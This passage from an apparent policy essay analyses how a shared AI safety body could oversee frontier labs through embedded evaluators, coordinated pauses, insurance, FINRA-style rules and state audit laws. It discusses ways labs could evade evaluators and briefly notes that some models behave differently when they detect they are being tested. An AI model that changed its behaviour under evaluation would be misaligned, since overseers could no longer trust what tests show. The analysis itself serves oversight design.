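Redaction is the more serious problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, which sounds much broader than the "narrowly defined" redactions it described in October.

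Anthropic said it was removing details that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable justification, since publishing them might also intensify the race. But METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment because they can't form their own. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

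According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A company that kept refusing would look as if it had something to hide, but readers wouldn't know what it was.

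Evaluators may also miss things because there is too much to read. One security executive said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier lab. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives this view some support. Its researchers had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and handed much of the analysis to AI agents that they considered far less reliable than people.

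Even when an evaluator spots a breach quickly, the other members may not hear of it for some time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A lab could also evade the evaluator by moving the work into a project outside the agreed scope, or by discussing it where the evaluator can't listen. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce makes this possible, because Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

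Transluce will give its full findings, including what the public can't see, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can also hear complaints about access, but it belongs to the same organisation as the company. A shared safety body could address this by having evaluators tell a small panel of outsiders whether a member had kept the common rules.

### When one failed test stops every lab

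An evaluator inside one lab can't make other labs pause. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme in which all participating developers stop related work when one developer's model fails a test. Their versions range from voluntary pauses under public pressure to pauses required by law. In the version closest to a safety body, one auditor tests the models of several developers, which have all agreed to pause if any model fails.

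Suppose labs A, B, C and D sign such an agreement, and the auditor finds that A's new model can break into well-defended networks by itself. A stops training and using the model. The auditor notifies B, C and D, which stop work that might produce the same capability. Researchers then study the danger and design safeguards. Each lab resumes only when it meets an agreed safety threshold.

The collective pause reduces what a lab loses by reporting a bad result. In an invented example, a two-month delay costs lab A 2 in lost sales, and another 4 if competitors overtake it in the meantime. Hiding the danger carries a 50% chance of discovery and a penalty of 5, for an expected cost of 2.5. A would therefore do better to hide the result if it had to pause alone and lose 6, but has reason to report it if everyone pauses and it loses only 2.

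But the same arrangement gives competitors less reason to expose a failure. Without the agreement, B would gladly reveal that A's model was dangerous, but under it, B would have to stop its own work too. Once a model fails, all four labs would gain from overturning the result, and only the auditor has a clear interest in defending it. A lab that is far behind might be an exception if its models are too weak for the pause to affect them, because it would then want the strictest possible test.

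Labs would sometimes be right to dispute a result. Suppose a test wrongly fails 5% of harmless models, and six members each submit four models a year. The chance of at least one false alarm each year is then 71%, compared with 46% for a body of three. The lab whose model failed could stop immediately while the others waited for a second, independent test. If the others paused only when a model failed both tests, the yearly chance of a false collective pause would drop to about 6%. But a second test gives a dangerous model another chance to pass, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

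The auditor learns of a danger as soon as it runs the right test, so a lab that wanted to evade the scheme would have to act before then. It could submit a weaker version of the model, train the model on questions like the auditor's, or delay the test until the model was ready for release. B could also claim to have paused but continue in secret. The auditor couldn't detect that by testing A's model, so the scheme would also need embedded evaluators or records of each lab's computing use.

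Breaking a pause also needs a penalty, since a lab that ignores one gains a two-month lead over labs that obey it. The other labs could respond by resuming work at once, but that would abandon the precaution. A fine would be better, and so would losing access to something the members share. Felstead also warns that US courts might treat a joint pause under any such contract as illegal, however dangerous the model was.

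### When would an insurer discipline a developer?

Unlike evaluators, insurers have their own money at stake in a developer's conduct. Trout lists several ways they can influence that conduct. An insurer can base each customer's premium on its risk, leave the customer to pay part of any loss, inspect the customer's work, and refuse a claim if the customer broke the terms of the policy. It can also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

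Insurance could matter most for a company that lawyers call "judgment-proof", meaning it can't pay for all the harm it might do. For example, a hypothetical lab worth $100 billion might have a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. If a precaution costing $2 billion a year halved that chance, it would save society $2.5 billion a year on average but save the lab only $0.5 billion, because the lab can't lose more than it is worth. The lab would therefore have no financial reason to take the precaution.

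If the law required the lab to insure the full $500 billion and the insurer priced the risk accurately, the precaution would cut the premium by $2.5 billion, so the lab would take it. If the lab had to insure only $200 billion, the precaution would save it $1 billion in premiums and $0.5 billion in its own expected losses, which still isn't enough to make the precaution worthwhile. If the insurer charged the same premium however the lab behaved, insurance could make the lab more careless than before.

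Trout expects insurance to reduce harm most for catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers. A company already has reason to prevent ordinary product faults because they would drive customers away. But insurers have often failed as private regulators. Some have charged too little to win business, and others have encouraged insured companies to tick boxes or hide information.

Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers. He doesn't expect such a mutual to form without government intervention. The law would require developers to buy catastrophe cover and would ban "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they insure. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, though he states that it didn't fund the research.

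A mutual insurer, like the one nuclear utilities own, gives rivals a direct reason to watch one another, because each pays part of the others' losses. AI developers might monitor each other less well than utilities do, because a lab that inspected a competitor could learn its secrets and because the insurer's owners might all prefer low premiums. Embedded evaluators could protect those secrets by giving the insurer a risk rating without showing its owners the evidence.

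If the insurer reviews a lab only when the policy comes up for renewal, it could take a year to discover a breach. The lab then pays more or loses its cover. Without a legal duty to insure, a rich developer could go without cover. Even with that duty, it could conceal near misses or put its riskiest research in a separate company with a smaller policy. Refusing to pay after an accident may also punish the victims, so the law could make the insurer compensate them first and then recover the money from the lab.

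Insurance against AI catastrophes is also hard to price. Insurers have no record of past ones from which to calculate a premium, and a premium based on guesswork might reward the wrong precautions. Trout examines cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism as precedents. These show that insurers sometimes price rare disasters, but reactor designs change much more slowly than frontier models.

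### What makes FINRA's rules bite

FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulator and the model for the planned Standards Authority, writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Its power over members comes mainly from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. An expelled broker therefore can't keep trading for the public, but an AI developer could leave a voluntary body and keep selling the same models.

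The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. Members of the public outnumber people from the industry on FINRA's board. FINRA learns of breaches from trading records, inspections and complaints. Member firms must also report certain violations of their own within 30 days of when they knew, or should have known, about them.

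This system has still failed badly. In 1994 two outside economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, used public price data to show that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted some leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. FINRA's well-funded predecessor, the NASD, owned the market and supervised the dealers. The SEC censured it in 1996 for failing to police them, and found that dealers had too much influence over its affairs.

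Warnings don't help if the regulator thinks the matter is outside its authority. Between 2003 and 2005, several people told the NASD, FINRA's predecessor, that one of its members, Allen Stanford's brokerage, might be selling fraudulent certificates of deposit. The scheme took about $7 billion from investors before the SEC shut it down in 2009. A review commissioned by FINRA's board found that staff had doubted whether they had authority over the certificates, which were issued by Stanford's bank in Antigua. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was also a member, but he ran his fraud through an advisory business that FINRA did not regulate.

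An AI body would have the same weakness if its rules covered released models but not internal ones. Its members could follow the rules for products while taking their biggest risks in research. FINRA's history suggests basing the body's authority on which company does the work and how dangerous the work is, so that a project stays covered if it moves to another department.

Compulsory membership also makes expulsion slower. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because expulsion would probably have put the firm out of business. If Congress required AI developers to join a self-regulator, courts would likely insist on similar government review. The self-regulator might need a separate power to order a short emergency halt, with a prompt appeal.

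### Could state laws do the same job?

No US law yet requires AI developers to join a self-regulator, but the law can require some of the checks that such a body would carry out. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and information about their tests. Anthropic wants a federal law that also requires regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator.

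The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Amodei's earlier, more far-reaching call for compulsory outside tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. A government agency could block or withdraw a model, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. A safety body could then do the detailed testing and refer any company that ignored the results to the agency.

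Audit laws such as Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic supported, could make it harder for a developer to escape scrutiny by leaving a voluntary body, because it would still have to undergo an audit. A state could also accept a certificate from the body's auditor as proof of compliance, which would give members a benefit that outsiders lacked. The law would need to give non-members another way to comply, or members could use their certificates to shut out competitors.

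Like the Accord, such laws could let a company choose a lenient auditor, or pass its audit by weakening the safety policy that the auditor checks. A state could prevent the worst cases by setting minimum tests, approving auditors, and requiring any auditor that a company dismisses to tell the state why.

An annual audit might also find a breach too late. California's law partly addresses this by generally requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for the largest labs. A lawsuit can cost them far more, but California did not sue OpenAI until November 2026, about four months after the Hugging Face attack. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", a claim no court has yet tested.

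Federal law could also override state audits. Anthropic accepts that a federal safety law should replace state rules on the matters it covers, provided states can still regulate AI in other areas. Such a law could strengthen or weaken the public backstop, depending on what Congress puts in place of the state rules.

### What should members agree to when they join?

A body that can't wait for legislation has to write its own rules into a contract. Entry tests are the easiest rules to get right, because applicants still want to join. The body could require a developer to show that evaluators already have access to its systems before giving it a vote. It should also retest members every year, since a company may dismiss its safety team after joining.

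Voting rules should make it hard for developers to weaken a standard together. Suppose a body has six developers and four critics, and any seven votes can change a rule. The developers then need to persuade only one critic. If a change needs a majority within each group, they need to persuade three critics, but three developers can also block a stricter rule. To limit that problem, the founders could write a timetable of tougher tests into the original agreement and require majorities in both groups to postpone them.

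Decisions about a breach need voters from outside the membership, since competitors may be lenient in case they are accused next. Paid panellists with fixed terms would have less reason to be lenient, especially if members couldn't remove them during a case.

Critics and evaluators need publication rights that don't depend on a member's goodwill. Agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI already include some of these rights. METR can challenge a redaction publicly, Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. A safety body could make all three standard and limit how long a member can delay publication. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a similar deadline would stop a member from holding back an embarrassing report indefinitely.

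Penalties should depend on the profit from a breach and the chance of catching it. If skipping six weeks of tests earned a lab $300 million and others had a 50% chance of finding out, the penalty would have to exceed $600 million. If an embedded evaluator raised the chance to 90%, about $333 million would be enough. A voluntary body might struggle to collect either sum, so members could place a deposit with an independent trustee when they join and forfeit part of it if the panel finds a breach.

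Smaller breaches need smaller penalties. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom found that long-lasting communities that shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems usually punished a first offence lightly and became stricter with repeat offenders. A lab that repeatedly filed reports a week late might get a private warning, then a published one, then a fine. Concealing a failed test should bring a heavy fine at once, since a warning wouldn't deter a lab planning a single very profitable breach.

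Expelling a company that breaks the rules frees it from them and removes the evaluators from where they are most needed. A body should normally first suspend the company's vote and its share of pooled resources, while keeping its duties and the evaluators' access in force. It should expel the company only if it refuses to let the evaluators work or to pay its fines.

A member might also resign just as it is about to overtake the others. A year's notice would give them time to respond, provided the rules still applied and evaluators kept their access throughout that year. Notice does less to prevent ordinary free riding. In the earlier coalition example, a lab in a large group gained 1.5 a round by leaving. At a discount factor of 0.9, that gain is worth 15 in total if the lab can leave immediately and still about 10 if it has to give four rounds' notice.

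The withdrawal rules also need careful drafting. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of notice remained. A safety body could avoid that argument by requiring a new, full notice period from any member that suspends or withdraws its notice. It could also keep the company's deposit until the evaluators have finished their last report.
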